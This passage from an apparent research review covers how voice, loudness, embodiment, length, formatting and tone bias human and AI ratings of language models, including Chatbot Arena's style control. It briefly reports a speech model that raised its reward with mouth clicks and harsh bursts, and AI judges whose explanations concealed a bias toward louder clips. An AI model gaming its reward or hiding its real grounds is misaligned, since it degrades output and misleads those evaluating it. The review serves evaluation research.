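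In another variation, listeners heard the earlier conversation instead of reading it. The average gap was 16.5 points when one voice spoke both parts and 29.1 when the user and the assistant had different voices. Nearly half of the one-voice group hardly varied their ratings. Among the slower half of that group, the gap was 19.6 points, about the same as when listeners read the conversation.

### Recommendations for collecting audio ratings

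Broukhim and colleagues recommend setting the cutoff for a tie separately for text, audio and each method of producing the speech. They also recommend collecting ratings on a continuous scale, because a vote for A or B discards the strength of the preference and leaves no way to adjust for order afterwards. Half of the raters should hear each answer first, so that the advantage of coming second cancels on average, though it still adds noise to individual votes.

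Finally, they propose using AI ratings to decide how many people should judge each pair. A single person's ratings matched the full group's winner on 76% to 78% of prompts when AI models gave the two answers very different scores, but on 49% to 52% when the AI scores were closest. The researchers suggest two raters if the AI scores differ by more than 9 points in audio or 23 in text, and three otherwise. This would cut the cost of rating the easier pairs by a third, but they chose the cutoffs using the same 100 prompts, so the rule needs testing on new ones. Two or three raters are also far fewer than the nine needed for good reliability.

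### The voice that sounds human and the voice people prefer

The choice of voice alone can determine the result of a comparison. In *Human-Likeness and Conversational Preference Diverge for Synthesized Agent Speech in Customer-Service Calls*, Girard, D'Avirro and colleagues (2026) had six commercial speech systems read 120 short replies that actors had improvised as customer-service agents. Listeners heard two systems speak the same reply. Half chose which agent sounded more like a real person, and the other half chose which one they would rather talk to.

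The table shows how often each of four systems would win against an average system.

| System | Sounds more human | Preferred to talk to |
|---|---|---|
| Rime | 68% | 49% |
| Deepgram | 55% | 40% |
| ElevenLabs | 51% | 61% |
| Google | 33% | 49% |

Rime would beat Google in about 81% of comparisons on human-likeness but only about half of comparisons on preference, according to the Bradley–Terry formula. The improvement for ElevenLabs could be due to chance, but the other three changes are statistically significant.

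In a second study, listeners compared the systems' speech with the actors' own recordings. They judged the system more human-like 19% of the time and preferred it 36% of the time. They preferred one system, Cartesia, about as often as the actor, although it sounded less human.

Voices within a system varied about three-quarters as much as the systems did, so a test with one voice per system may mostly compare voices rather than systems. The testing firm Artificial Analysis deals with this on one leaderboard by having every system clone the same eight voices, according to *HeyGen Voice* (2026).

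Listeners in both of Girard and colleagues' groups tended to choose faster speech with fewer pauses between clauses. Voices with more varied pitch did better on preference but not on human-likeness. The researchers also tried three programs that predict how natural a voice sounds. All three scored the actors below every synthetic system, and none reliably predicted whom listeners would prefer to talk to.

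A more appealing voice does not necessarily change what people believe. In *What's the Difference?*, Röthlingshöfer, Löffler and colleagues (2026) gave 81 people descriptions of symptoms and asked them to choose a diagnosis. Participants then heard an AI agree or disagree, in a flat synthetic voice or a human-like one with breaths and hesitations, and chose again. The explanation for each diagnosis was the same in both voices.

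Participants changed their diagnosis in 45.7% of cases when the AI disagreed with them and 1.2% when it agreed. Agreement raised their confidence by about one point on a seven-point scale, while disagreement hardly changed it. The voice had no detectable effect on diagnoses, confidence or response time, even though participants rated the human-like voice as warmer and more trustworthy.

Average confidence differed between the two voices by at most about 0.15 points, a fairly precise result. The result for diagnoses is much less precise, and a moderate effect could have gone undetected. Participants found both voices fairly artificial and equally competent. Nobody voted on the advice, so people might still have preferred the warmer voice in a comparison while following its advice no more often.

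### Loudness and automatic judges

Loudness can affect ratings even when the words and speaker stay the same. In *Louder, Longer, Livelier*, Huo, Mehta and colleagues (2026) asked 15 listeners which of two clips sounded more natural and had better speech quality, and gave a similar task to five AI models that judge pairs of recordings. Some clips were copies made 6 decibels louder, which roughly doubles the signal's amplitude. Others used more words to say the same thing, or came from actors who spoke the same sentence in different moods. The table counts a tie as half a vote for each clip.

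| Changed clip | Listeners chose it | AI judges chose it (average) |
|---|---|---|
| 6 decibels louder | 61% | 58% |
| Fuller wording | 55% | 71% |
| Happy instead of neutral | 41% | 53% |
| Sad instead of neutral | 22% | 40% |

Listeners preferred the louder clip about 61% of the time, which corresponds to a $\gamma$ of about 0.46, or 80 points on the usual Elo scale. This estimate is rough because it comes from only 88 judgments of 12 pairs, and the 61% has a margin of error of about 6 percentage points. But differences in loudness are easy to remove, and Röthlingshöfer and colleagues had set both of their voices to the same loudness.

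Huo and colleagues call an audible cue an acoustic shortcut if it sways an AI judge despite being irrelevant to the quality being judged, or if it sways the judge much more than it sways people. Loudness meets the first condition, because turning up a recording doesn't improve the speech. Fuller wording meets the second, because the AI judges strongly favored it, while the human listeners showed only a slight preference that could be due to chance. Length alone doesn't explain this, since the judges tended to choose against clips that the researchers had lengthened by adding silence or repeating the words. The judges were also more favorable to happy delivery than the listeners were. Both disliked sad delivery, but the listeners disliked it more.

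The judges' written explanations rarely revealed these shortcuts. One judge, UniSRM, chose the louder clip 57.5% of the time, but its explanations never contained words such as "loud" or "volume" and instead referred to naturalness and prosody (the rhythm and melody of speech). Scoring each clip separately also often hid the preference. Another judge, SQ-LLM, gave louder and quieter versions identical scores, but chose the louder one 59% of the time when it heard them together.

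Huo and colleagues recommend that developers equalize loudness and trim silence at both ends of each clip before using such judges. Developers should also present every pair in both orders, because one judge, when comparing fuller and shorter wording, chose the second clip in 92% of its decisive comparisons. They should check the judges against human listeners when a cue such as emotion might be a legitimate part of quality.

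### When the reward model hears the voice

Cho and colleagues trained text-only reward models on votes from people who had listened to about 20,000 pairs of answers. Such a model can learn that listeners want shorter answers, but not which voice they like, because it has to give two recordings of the same words the same score.

If listeners vote for a warm or loud voice, a reward model that takes in audio can learn to score that voice higher whatever the words are, because the voice is part of its input. Assigning voices at random doesn't protect this model the way it protects a text-only one, for which differences in voice are only noise. *Imitation Learning for Elder-Facing Speech Synthesis* (2026) describes a reward model that receives no text, only a numerical summary of the speaking style, and is designed to score delivery rather than words.

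Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SDiaReward*, trained two reward models for spoken dialogue with a Bradley–Terry loss. Most training pairs consisted of a recording of human speech and a synthetic version of the same words, so a text-only reward model could do no better than guess on them. The larger model identified the human recording in 96.6% of test pairs, compared with 72.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general-purpose Google model that accepts audio.

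Lu and colleagues labeled the human recording as the winner in every one of these training pairs, without asking listeners to vote. They later asked people to judge a random sample of 20 pairs from the full test set, which also included some pairs with different wording, and people agreed with the labels 76.7% of the time. The customer-service listeners preferred the human actor in only about 64% of comparisons. A reward model trained on such labels learns to recognize human speech, which only partly matches what listeners prefer.

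The model may also learn features of a recording that are unrelated to the speaker. Many of the human clips came from YouTube and had background noise. The model identified every one of these in the test, so it may have partly relied on the noise. With synthetic speech from three engines it had not encountered in training, it identified the human version in 91% to 98% of pairs. This suggests it had not just memorized one engine's flaws, but it could still have used clues in the human recordings.

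Lu and colleagues warn that a reward model could favor clean studio sound even when the dialogue is worse. They added a term to the training penalty to keep scores near zero, but scores still depended on where a clip came from. Winning clips from YouTube scored around 0.8, while the median for winning studio clips was −0.24.

Developers already use audio reward models to change how speech models sound. Meta's *GSRM*, by Shen, Jayashankar and colleagues (2026), describes one trained on people's ratings of how natural speech sounded. The researchers then used its scores to train a speech model. Listeners found the new version more natural than the old one in 82% of comparisons and less natural in 12%, with the rest tied.

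An automatic speech judge can rank systems correctly but get the gaps between them wrong. The judge in *REAL* (2026) ranked four systems in the same order as listeners did, but it underestimated one system's win rate by 14.6 points and overestimated another's by 13.4 points.

Training against a reward model can also make speech worse. *RRPO* (2025) describes an emotional speech model that learned to add mouth clicks and harsh bursts on consonants such as "p" and "t". These sounds raised its reward but lowered speech quality. When the researchers trained with a reward model that was harder to exploit, listeners found the speech more expressive and more natural.

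## The same language model in a robot, an avatar or a speaker

Developers also put language models in robots that gesture as they talk and in avatars, which are animated characters on a screen. These add cues outside the text, such as a face or a presence in the room, that might change how good the answers seem.

Most experiments on this use the same model throughout, but people talk with the robot or avatar live, so the model writes new replies for each person. Any difference in ratings may come partly from differences in the replies.

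### Botson and ChatGPT

A small robot called Botson seemed less helpful than a plain voice when both ran on GPT-4o. In *Botson*, Abu-raddaha, Bellaire and colleagues (2026) asked six people to solve a small crossword with help from the robot and from a voice-only version of ChatGPT. Three people started with the robot and three with the voice. To talk to the robot, they pressed a button and spoke. GPT-4o returned a short reply and a label such as "happy" or "serious", and the robot read out the reply and made a matching gesture.

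On a scale from 1 to 5, participants gave ChatGPT an average of 4.33 for helpfulness and the robot 2.83. They also rated which one they trusted more to give correct or useful answers, from 1 (strongly the voice) to 5 (strongly the robot). The average was 3.00, which could mean that everyone was neutral or that opposite preferences canceled out.

The researchers report no significance test, and six people are too few to support a firm conclusion. A sign test, which counts only which agent each person rated higher, would reach the usual 5% threshold only if all six people rated ChatGPT higher, with no ties.

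Even a reliable gap would not show that the body caused it. Botson had a deliberately robotic voice, and participants said ChatGPT sounded more natural and conversation with it flowed better. The robot's instructions also limited each reply to about 30 words, so the two agents probably gave different answers. Half of the participants found the robot more fun, but its average helpfulness rating was lower.

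### The same robot behind a screen

In *Understanding Large-Language Model (LLM)-powered Human-Robot Interaction*, Kim, Lee and Mutlu (2024) hid a robot to separate the effect of its body from the effect of its voice. Their 32 participants used GPT-3.5 in three ways: by typing, by talking to a humanoid robot called Pepper hidden behind a black screen, and by talking to Pepper in full view. Each person did one kind of task, such as making a drink, haggling over a used item, packing for a trip or writing a story.

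The three versions did not differ significantly in how intelligent or likeable they seemed. People were more satisfied with typing than with the hidden voice, but typing had only a marginal advantage over the visible robot. Kim and colleagues attribute these differences to failures in the spoken conversations, such as misheard words and interruptions. The hidden voice had the most failures, followed by the visible robot and then text. When people could see Pepper, its tilted head and lowered arms helped them tell whether it had finished speaking.

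The ratings varied widely and the sample was small, so the study could have missed a modest effect on perceived intelligence. The interviews suggest that the best form depends on the task. Six participants preferred the robot for learning to make a drink because they could ask questions while their hands were busy. In the storytelling task, seven found speaking harder than typing, and four felt uncomfortable with the robot watching them while they tried to think.

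A larger comparison also found no clear advantage for a robot. In *Exploring the Effect of Robotic Embodiment and Empathetic Tone of LLMs* (Darwesh, Singh and colleagues, 2025), 60 people talked to either the robot Pepper or a voice chatbot on a laptop. Both used GPT-4o, spoke in either an empathetic or a neutral tone, and asked for help with a fundraiser for a fictional woman in difficulty. Trust and likeability ratings did not differ significantly between the four groups. People offered to volunteer for an average of 3.7 hours after talking to the robot and 3.8 after talking to the chatbot.

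The published test of volunteering hours has an error, because its degrees of freedom do not fit a sample of 60. Recalculating the test from the published averages and standard deviations still gives a result far from significance (p ≈ 0.4). But the margin of error on the difference between robot and chatbot is about 1.4 hours, so the study cannot rule out a sizable effect in either direction.

### A virtual human for peer support

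An avatar may also put some people off. For *Investigating AI in Peer Support via Multi-Module System-Driven Embodied Conversational Agents*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2025) asked ten people with psychological training to play a distressed first-year student. Each talked to four versions of a supportive agent, all using GPT-4o. Two were generic and two followed a structure based on cognitive behavioral therapy (CBT), and each type came as a voice alone and as a virtual human. The table shows average ratings from 0 to 10.

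| Rating | Voice only | Virtual human | Generic | CBT-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | 7.50 | 7.05 | 7.10 | 7.45 |
| Quality of the conversation | 7.50 | 7.00 | 7.20 | 7.30 |
| How well it addressed their concerns | 8.15 | 7.20 | 7.55 | 7.80 |

Adding the virtual human changed all three averages more than switching to the CBT-based version did. If this held in a larger study, a team comparing two designs could easily mistake the effect of an avatar for an improvement in the dialogue.

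Wen and colleagues report descriptive figures but no significance tests. A rough calculation from their standard deviations puts the gap in the last row at about twice its standard error, which is borderline. The gaps in trust and quality are smaller than their standard errors. Even this calculation wrongly treats repeated ratings from the same ten people as independent. The generic voice-only agent may also have sounded different from the avatar, because it used ChatGPT's own voice mode.

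Participants' comments were mixed. One person found it easier to talk to a friendly face, while another was distressed by the avatar's negative expressions. A third liked the voice-only version because it let them imagine someone they trusted.

A model's appeal may also depend on the body it speaks through. *Scalable AI-based clinical communication training and automated assessment* (2026) compares GPT-4o-mini with a model customized to seem human, using the same kind of avatar for both. Of 59 participants, 32 found GPT-4o-mini more natural and human-like, 13 chose the customized model, and 14 noticed no difference. GPT-4o-mini's lead is unlikely to be chance. More people also wanted to use GPT-4o-mini again (27 compared with 18), but that difference could easily be chance. Votes on text alone may therefore be a poor guide to which model people will prefer in an avatar.

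### AI managers with and without faces

A body can also introduce social cues such as gender. In *Visual Anthropomorphism Shifts Evaluations of Gendered AI Managers*, Han, Cui and Yasseri (2026) ran two experiments in which people solved an online puzzle together. The researchers told participants that an AI manager would give the best player a small bonus, but the choice was random. Before and after the decision, participants rated managers on fairness, trust, competence, leadership and two measures of willingness to work together.

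In the first experiment, 1,157 people read a short description that called the manager "she", "he" or "the manager". Gender had no detectable effect on any of the six ratings. In the second, 1,348 people saw a computer-generated face and no description. Those who thought the face looked feminine rated the manager higher on trust (p = 0.016) and competence (p = 0.002) than those who thought it looked masculine.

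Perceived gender had very small effects, accounting for about 0.6% of the variation in trust and 0.9% in competence after setting aside the other factors. Whether the person had won the bonus accounted for 7.2% of the variation in trust and 5.9% in competence. Gender's effect on competence would remain statistically significant after a standard correction for testing six ratings, but its effect on trust would not.

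It is also unclear how much of the difference the face itself caused. Some people saw the "male" face as feminine or the "female" one as masculine, so Han and colleagues grouped participants by how they perceived the face rather than by which face they had been assigned. The groups were therefore no longer random, and a person who already trusted the manager might have judged its face to be more feminine. The second experiment also left out the written description of the manager's competence, so the two experiments differed in more than the presence of a face. The managers only handed out a bonus and did not answer questions, so the results show how a face can affect trust in an AI but not how it affects votes on answers.

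### Earlier evidence for physical presence

Research from before today's language models was more favorable to robots. *Embodiment in Socially Interactive Robots* (2019) surveys 65 studies that compared physical robots with virtual or bodiless agents. Of the results on how people perceived the agent, 43 favored the physical robot, 7 were neutral and 7 went against it. Of the results on how well people did at a task, 37 favored it, 12 were neutral and 3 went against it.

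These counts show the direction of the results but not the size of the advantage, and they give small and large studies equal weight. Many of the outcomes also have little to do with answer quality. In one study, people were more likely to follow strange requests, such as throwing books in the trash, when they came from a physical robot. This is evidence that a physical robot has more influence on people, but that doesn't necessarily make them better judges of its answers.

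Being in the same room may matter more than having a body. *The benefit of being physically present* (Li, 2015) reviewed 33 experiments and found that robots were more persuasive and were viewed more positively when they were physically present than when they appeared on a screen. But people responded no differently to a robot and a virtual character when both were on a screen. This fits the peer-support study, in which the virtual human had no clear benefit, but it does not explain the results for Botson and Pepper, which were in the room.

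The evidence on trust is more mixed. *Responsible Personalisation* (Andriella, Rezzani and colleagues, 2026), a review of robots that adapt to their users, cites studies that found no significant difference in trust between a robot and its virtual counterpart or between a robot and a smart speaker. In healthcare, however, people trusted robots more than tablets and followed their instructions more. In another experiment, described in *AI Apology* (2024), people trusted both a physical robot and a virtual one more than a map display, with no reported difference between the two robots. The size of a robot's advantage therefore depends partly on what researchers compare it with.

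### When a human-like body lowers trust

Making the body more human may help only up to a point. The uncanny valley is the idea that people like machines more as they become more human-like, until they look almost human and start to seem eerie.

*Would You Rely on an Eerie Agent?* (Alipour, Hartmann and Alimardani, 2025) reviewed 53 studies of uncanny appearance and trust, 41 of which tested the link between them. Seventeen found a direct effect, 24 found an effect that was indirect or depended on other factors, and 10 found no effect. Some studies fell into both of the first two groups. The review counts outcomes such as perceived competence and willingness to interact as well as trust.

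In a study of 505 people, an almost human-like robot lost less trust as a tutor than as a hotel receptionist. In another study, trust dropped for nearly human faces among younger and middle-aged adults but not among people over 60. Mismatched features, such as a realistic face with an artificial voice, could also lower trust.

Good advice and a good bedside manner can make up for an eerie appearance. In one experiment with 441 people, a 3D-animated doctor seemed eerier than a cartoon or a real person. The doctor's bedside manner mattered more than eeriness, which did not significantly affect how competent the doctor seemed or whether people intended to follow the advice.

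Most of this evidence comes from brief impressions. In 42 of the 53 studies, people only looked at images, videos or transcripts, and 46 studies relied entirely on self-reports. Alipour and colleagues found no study that measured trust through behavior in a live encounter. First impressions may also fade. In one of the few experiments with a live robot, 48 people felt less uneasy after it introduced itself, and they rated it as more competent after playing a game with it.

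### Why the findings conflict

Much of the disagreement probably arises because the studies compared robots with different alternatives. Earlier studies often compared a robot with its own image on a screen. The Botson study compared its robot with a commercial product that had a better voice and smoother turn-taking. This difference in speech could outweigh any benefit of the robot's body, as with the expressive voice in the audio experiments.

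Fluent speech can also raise expectations that the body fails to meet. One person whom the robot Pepper taught to make a drink said its speech was very good but its movements seemed random, which made it "kind of creepy". People who typed to the same model did not look for gestures. A better language model could therefore make a clumsy robot seem worse. Movements may also not be comparable between bodies. *Appearance* (2021) notes that one algorithm can produce behavior that looks very different in a virtual character and in a physical robot.

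Delays also make comparisons harder. A spoken system has to work out when a person has finished talking, and if it misjudges this, it interrupts or leaves a silence. Darwesh and colleagues' system waited for four seconds of silence before it processed what someone had said, and participants asked for faster replies. The robot and the chatbot both had this delay, so it should not favor either one, but it may have made both seem worse and hidden a benefit of the robot's body.

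Novelty could raise a robot's ratings in a short test, but there is little evidence that it does. Among the people who talked to Pepper in that study, those who already knew the robot rated the interaction higher than newcomers did. In a longer study that Andriella and colleagues cite, people also trusted a robot more in later sessions. A five-minute session is too short to show whether people will keep enjoying a robot.

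The situation can change ratings even when the agent's body stays the same. *Toward Self-Repairing Ubiquitous Robots Using Goal-Oriented Agentic AI in Human-Robot Interactions* (Frederiksen, 2026) describes a study in which 20 people connected real wires with spoken help from an animated face. An earlier group had done a similar task online with virtual wires. On a seven-point scale, ratings of trust and competence were 4.87 with real wires and 5.74 online (p = 0.037), while helpfulness did not differ significantly. Frederiksen suggests that people were more cautious with real hardware because they worried about making mistakes. Frederiksen did not randomly assign people to the two versions, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

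Many studies measure how much people like an agent, which is only loosely related to whether its answers are good. *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions* (Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) found, across more than 2,000 interactions with language models, that people who saw a model as warmer also tended to find it more useful and trustworthy. Reported trust can also differ from reliance. Alipour and colleagues cite an experiment in which people said they trusted a more human-like agent more, but whether they took its advice depended mainly on how good the advice was.

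### Recording the body with the vote

None of the preference datasets described so far records whether raters got the answers from a robot, an avatar, a speaker or a chat window, and none of the robot and avatar studies above describes a dataset that does. Without that record, if a developer pooled votes collected through a robot and a chat window, nobody could later check how much the robot had affected the votes.

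Like other cues outside the text, the robot could still affect a text-only reward model through features of its replies, such as their length. In the crossword task, the robot gave short replies and received low ratings, perhaps because of its voice. A reward model trained on many such ratings could learn to penalize short replies even in a chat window, where there is no voice.

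## Warmth, emoji and formatting in leaderboard votes

In most leaderboard votes, people compare written answers that differ in length, formatting and friendliness. Because these cues are in the text, a leaderboard operator can measure them after the vote and try to remove their influence from the ranking.

Chatbot Arena, then run by the research group LMSYS, first adjusted its rankings for style in August 2024. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* was written to explain why OpenAI's small model GPT-4o mini ranked so high and Anthropic's Claude so low, when people's own experience suggested otherwise.

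### How style control works

In an ordinary Bradley–Terry leaderboard, the predicted outcome of each vote depends only on which two models are competing. Style control also accounts for features of the two answers. LMSYS began with the number of tokens, headers, bold phrases and lists in each answer.

A plain difference in length would be misleading, because 20 extra tokens hardly change a long answer but double a short one. LMSYS therefore divided the difference by the total:

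$$x = \frac{f_A - f_B}{f_A + f_B}$$

Here $f$ is the count of a feature in each answer. For answers of 520 and 500 tokens, $x$ is about 0.02, while for answers of 40 and 20 tokens it is 0.33. Because of this scaling, if only one answer has headers, $x$ is 1 whether it has one header or ten, so the regression treats light and heavy use alike.

LMSYS then normalized each $x$ to put the features on a common scale. This usually means dividing by the standard deviation, which measures how much $x$ typically varies between pairs of answers. The regression has the same form as the vote equation in the first section, but with a separate weight $\gamma$ for each of the four features, and it estimates these weights together with the models' scores.

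The regression can separate a model's strength from the effect of its style because the model's answers are sometimes longer than its rival's and sometimes shorter. If models win more often when their answers are longer, length gets a positive weight. The scores then estimate which model would win if both answers had the same length and formatting.

Chen, Chiang and colleagues added emoji and tone to the same method in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (April 2025). The table shows the weights on length and formatting from both years.

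| Feature | 2024: length and formatting | 2024: length only | 2024: formatting only | 2025: with emoji and tone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.249 | 0.267 | – | 0.238 |
| Lists | 0.031 | – | 0.111 | 0.020 |
| Headers | 0.024 | – | 0.044 | 0.029 |
| Bold | 0.019 | – | 0.056 | 0.014 |

Length matters far more than formatting. With the 2025 weight, an answer that is one unit longer than its rival in an otherwise even contest wins

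$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-0.238}} \approx 56\%$$

of the votes, which is worth about 41 points on the usual Elo scale. How much longer "one unit" is depends on the standard deviation. If that were 0.3, for example, one unit would mean an answer nearly twice as long as its rival. One unit of all three formatting features together would win less than 52% of the votes.

The weight on lists falls from 0.111 to 0.031 when the regression also includes length. Answers with lists tend to be longer, so much of the apparent preference for lists is a preference for length or for whatever longer answers contain.

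The raw votes on another leaderboard show a similar pattern. Scale AI found that the answer on the left won 20% of comparisons when it was 2,000 tokens shorter than the other answer, and 67% when it was 2,000 tokens longer. These figures are not adjusted for which models wrote the answers, so they mix the effect of length with differences in quality.

### Which models moved

Before LMSYS adjusted for style, five models shared 6th place. After the adjustment, they ranged from 4th to 18th. The table shows these five and Claude 3 Opus, an older model from Anthropic.

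| Model | No adjustment | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash (experimental) | 6 | 8 | 9 | 9 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

LMSYS also said that Meta's Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially, but the full adjustment did not change its overall rank. On a subset of hard prompts, Llama rose from 4th to 3rd, GPT-4o mini fell from 4th to 11th, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 2nd to a tie for 1st.

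Length has the largest weight, yet Claude 3 Opus gained much more from the adjustment for formatting than from the one for length. An adjustment changes a model's standing only if its answers differ from its rivals' on that feature, so Opus probably used less formatting than its rivals. The formatting weights are larger when length is left out, so the weights in that column include some of the effect of length.

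Changes in rank can also exaggerate changes in score. When many models have nearly equal scores, a few points can move one of them several places.

Scale AI's adjustments had similar effects. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 1st to 4th after an adjustment for length, and OpenAI's o3 rose from 9th to 5th after one for formatting. Scale AI noticed that o3 often returned plain text when called through its API, the interface developers use. It did not ask the model for formatting and showed voters the output unchanged. The votes against o3 may therefore reflect how Scale AI set it up more than what the model can do.

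### Emoji and tone

Chen, Chiang and colleagues extended the analysis because Chatbot Arena's users had noticed newer models becoming more expressive. They counted the emoji in each answer and had Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash classify the answer's tone, from very negative to very positive. They told Gemini to ignore the user's messages and any positive or negative subject matter.

They fitted the weights twice, once alongside length and formatting and once without them.

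| Feature | With length and formatting | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| Very positive | 0.0285 | 0.0419 |
| Positive | 0.0146 | 0.0262 |
| Neutral | −0.0258 | −0.0463 |
| Negative | −0.0428 | −0.0516 |
| Very negative | −0.0034 | 0.0008 |
| Emoji count | −0.0039 | −0.0048 |

Extra emoji did not win votes in this analysis. But the tone classifier's input included emoji as well as words, and an answer full of smiling faces is more likely to be labelled very positive. The weight on tone may therefore include some of the appeal of emoji. A regression with emoji but no tone labels would help settle this.

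Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time, but this probably overstates the effect of tone. That win rate is a log-odds gap of 0.56, while the gap between their regression weights is only 0.05. Normalization makes the two figures hard to compare, but even if undoing it tripled the regression gap, tone would account for less than a third of the raw gap. The rest could come from better models being more cheerful, or from cheerful answers being longer.

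The prompt also affects which tone people want. Very negative answers beat mildly negative ones 65% of the time and neutral ones 54% of the time. Chen, Chiang and colleagues suggest that these votes come from users who asked the chatbot to insult them as a joke. For such a user, the negative tone is part of the content they asked for.

Adjusting for tone, emoji, length and formatting together lowered the ranks of xAI's Grok-3 and Meta's Llama-4-Maverick-Experimental. It raised the rank of Claude 3.7, which has a more neutral style.

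### The Llama 4 episode

The experimental Llama model was already controversial by then. When Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, the version on the leaderboard was not the one the public could download. Willison (2025), in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, wrote that people were using Arena scores to evaluate billions of dollars of investment.

LMArena, the company that by then ran the leaderboard, responded with a public statement, which Willison (2025) quoted. It said that Meta should have made it clearer that the entry, Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental, was "a customized model to optimize for human ...". LMArena also released more than 2,000 head-to-head results for the public to examine and added the downloadable version to the site.

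LMSYS (2024) had already limited the public leaderboard to models that outsiders could download, access through an API or use as a service. LMArena said that Meta's interpretation of the policy "did not match what we expect from model providers" and promised to update the rules.

In their tone analysis, Chen, Chiang and colleagues named Meta's experimental model and Grok-3 as examples of models with strong stylistic and emotional appeal. The Meta model's drop after the adjustment suggests that length, formatting and tone had helped it, but the drop doesn't measure what Meta's customization added. Raters would have to compare the experimental and downloadable versions on the same prompts to measure that, and even then the two might differ in substance as well as style.

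The experimental model still did well in later votes without an adjustment for style. It came ninth in an example from LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, which introduces the leaderboard's open-source code. The example fits a plain Bradley–Terry model to votes from April to July 2025.

Arena's current rules deal more directly with a mismatch between versions. Under *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, last updated in April 2026, a developer can have a model listed shortly before its public release only after confirming in writing that the listed and released versions are identical. If they differ, Arena removes the model until it can test it again. Since September 2025, Arena has also marked a score as preliminary if the votes came from anonymous testing before release. The mark stays until the public version has collected enough new votes.

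These rules make it more likely that the ranked model is the one people can use, but they don't stop a developer from designing that model to win votes. Developers can still test several unreleased variants, and Arena gives them the results and conversation data. A developer who releases the variant with the most votes may be choosing the one with the most appealing manner.

### How the leaderboard treats style now

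Style control is now the default on Arena's main text leaderboard, but Arena also publishes the unadjusted scores. It does the same for its vision, search and document leaderboards. Zilinskas and colleagues recommended a similar approach for Compar:IA.

The weights do not carry over to every kind of task. In August 2025, Arena's search leaderboard went back to plain Bradley–Terry scores by default because style affected votes on search answers differently from votes in ordinary chat (*Leaderboard Changelog*). For ordinary chat, LMArena (2025) found the weights fairly stable between April and July of that year.

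Arena now uses the same technique for biases unrelated to writing. In March 2026 it began turning 10% of its one-model chats into comparisons between two randomly chosen models. The votes favored the answer on the left and models from the same company as the model the user had been talking to. Arena added a term for each bias to the regression before it counted the votes.

### What the regression cannot show

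Style control compares answers that models happened to write, so length may be a proxy for other qualities of an answer. LMSYS gives the example of a reasoning question, where an answer that explains each step is longer and may also be better. The regression can't separate the effect of the extra words on people's votes from the effect of the explanation.

Suppose model X's answers are one unit longer than model Y's on average, and X wins 60% of their contests. With a weight of 0.238 on length, style control lowers X's expected share of wins to 54%. If half of that weight reflects useful content, the share should be 57%, and style control underrates X by about 21 Elo points.

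Scale AI's results probably contain an example of this problem. Its regression gave a positive weight to loading time, as if people preferred to wait. Scale AI suggests that users associate a longer wait with a more thorough answer, but warns that unmeasured factors could explain the result. The study of congestion on Compar:IA, which came closer to isolating the effect of waiting, found no such benefit. Differences between the two sites' users could explain the discrepancy, but Scale AI's slower answers may also have been better in ways its regression did not measure.

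Style control also doesn't adjust directly for traits that nobody has measured. The 2024 version didn't measure tone, so a model's adjusted score still benefited from any votes won by a cheerful tone. The 2025 version added tone but had no features for humor, flattery or hedging. The appeal of these traits still affects a model's adjusted score, except to the extent that they correlate with length, formatting or tone.

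LMSYS acknowledged these limits and said it hoped to run randomized trials on length and formatting. A formatting trial could compare plain and formatted versions of the same answer. Length is harder to test because it is difficult to make an answer much longer without adding content.

### Persona as a label and persona as wording

Warmth and formality are often part of a persona, a character that a model keeps up from one answer to the next. A persona can also be a label shown beside the answer, such as a name, a job title or a stated personality. A label can be changed without changing the answer, but changing a persona expressed through the wording means rewriting the answer, which may alter what it says as well as how it sounds.

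A clean test of a label would show raters the same answer under two descriptions, such as "a cheerful assistant" and "a medical specialist". Some experiments come close, including those in which Cox and colleagues used a panel about expert knowledge, Han and colleagues called a manager "she" or "he", and Efendić and colleagues used forecasts from a colleague or an algorithm. The label mattered in some of these experiments but not others, and none of them measured votes between two answers.

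Arena hides one important label, the models' names, until after the vote. Users can still ask a model who it is, so since July 2025 Arena has used a language model to find such prompts and discard the votes. This removes less than 4% of all votes.

A model's character still shows in its answers when its name is hidden. This may explain why models have an advantage when the user has just been talking to a model from the same company, since a familiar manner might feel like a better continuation. Similarly, LMArena found in 2025 that Google's Gemini models did worse in later rounds of a conversation, but that the decline was smaller when the previous winning answer had also come from a Gemini model. Another possible explanation is that models write better answers when the earlier text resembles their own. Neither analysis separates this effect from users' preference for a familiar manner.

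### Warmth and competence

Kadambi and colleagues varied a persona's wording by instructing Google's Gemini 2.0 to show minimal, medium or maximal warmth, and the same three levels of competence. Fifty-eight people talked to all nine combinations about biology, history, healthy living or relationships, and rated each on seven-point scales. The table shows the change in ratings from minimal to maximal.

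| Trait | Trust | Usefulness | Human-likeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warmth | +0.60 | +0.53 | +1.31 |
| Competence | +2.31 | +3.02 | No detectable effect |

Competence raised trust ratings nearly four times as much as warmth did, and it raised usefulness ratings nearly six times as much. Almost all of the benefit of warmth came from increasing it from minimal to medium, and increasing it further to maximal had no detectable effect on any of the three ratings. A developer may therefore gain little by making an already friendly model friendlier.

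Maximal warmth also made the model seem more competent than minimal warmth did (by 0.40 points), and maximal competence made it seem warmer than minimal competence did (by 0.86). This resembles the finding that crowdworkers reported more factual errors in cautious answers. But the instructions also changed the content of the replies, and unfriendly replies may have been less helpful, so the experiment measures the effect of the whole persona rather than of warm wording alone.

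### The same answer in a warm tone

In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six difficult multiple-choice questions, each with an answer from a chatbot built on GPT-4.1. Three of the six answers were wrong. People could search the web, question the chatbot or consult other AI tools before choosing, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited.

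Half of the participants, chosen at random, used a neutral chatbot, and the others used a warm one. To keep the facts the same, the researchers had the warm chatbot rewrite the neutral one's answers. Each rewritten answer began with "Amazing question!", used emoji and emotional words, and ended with an offer to explore the topic further.

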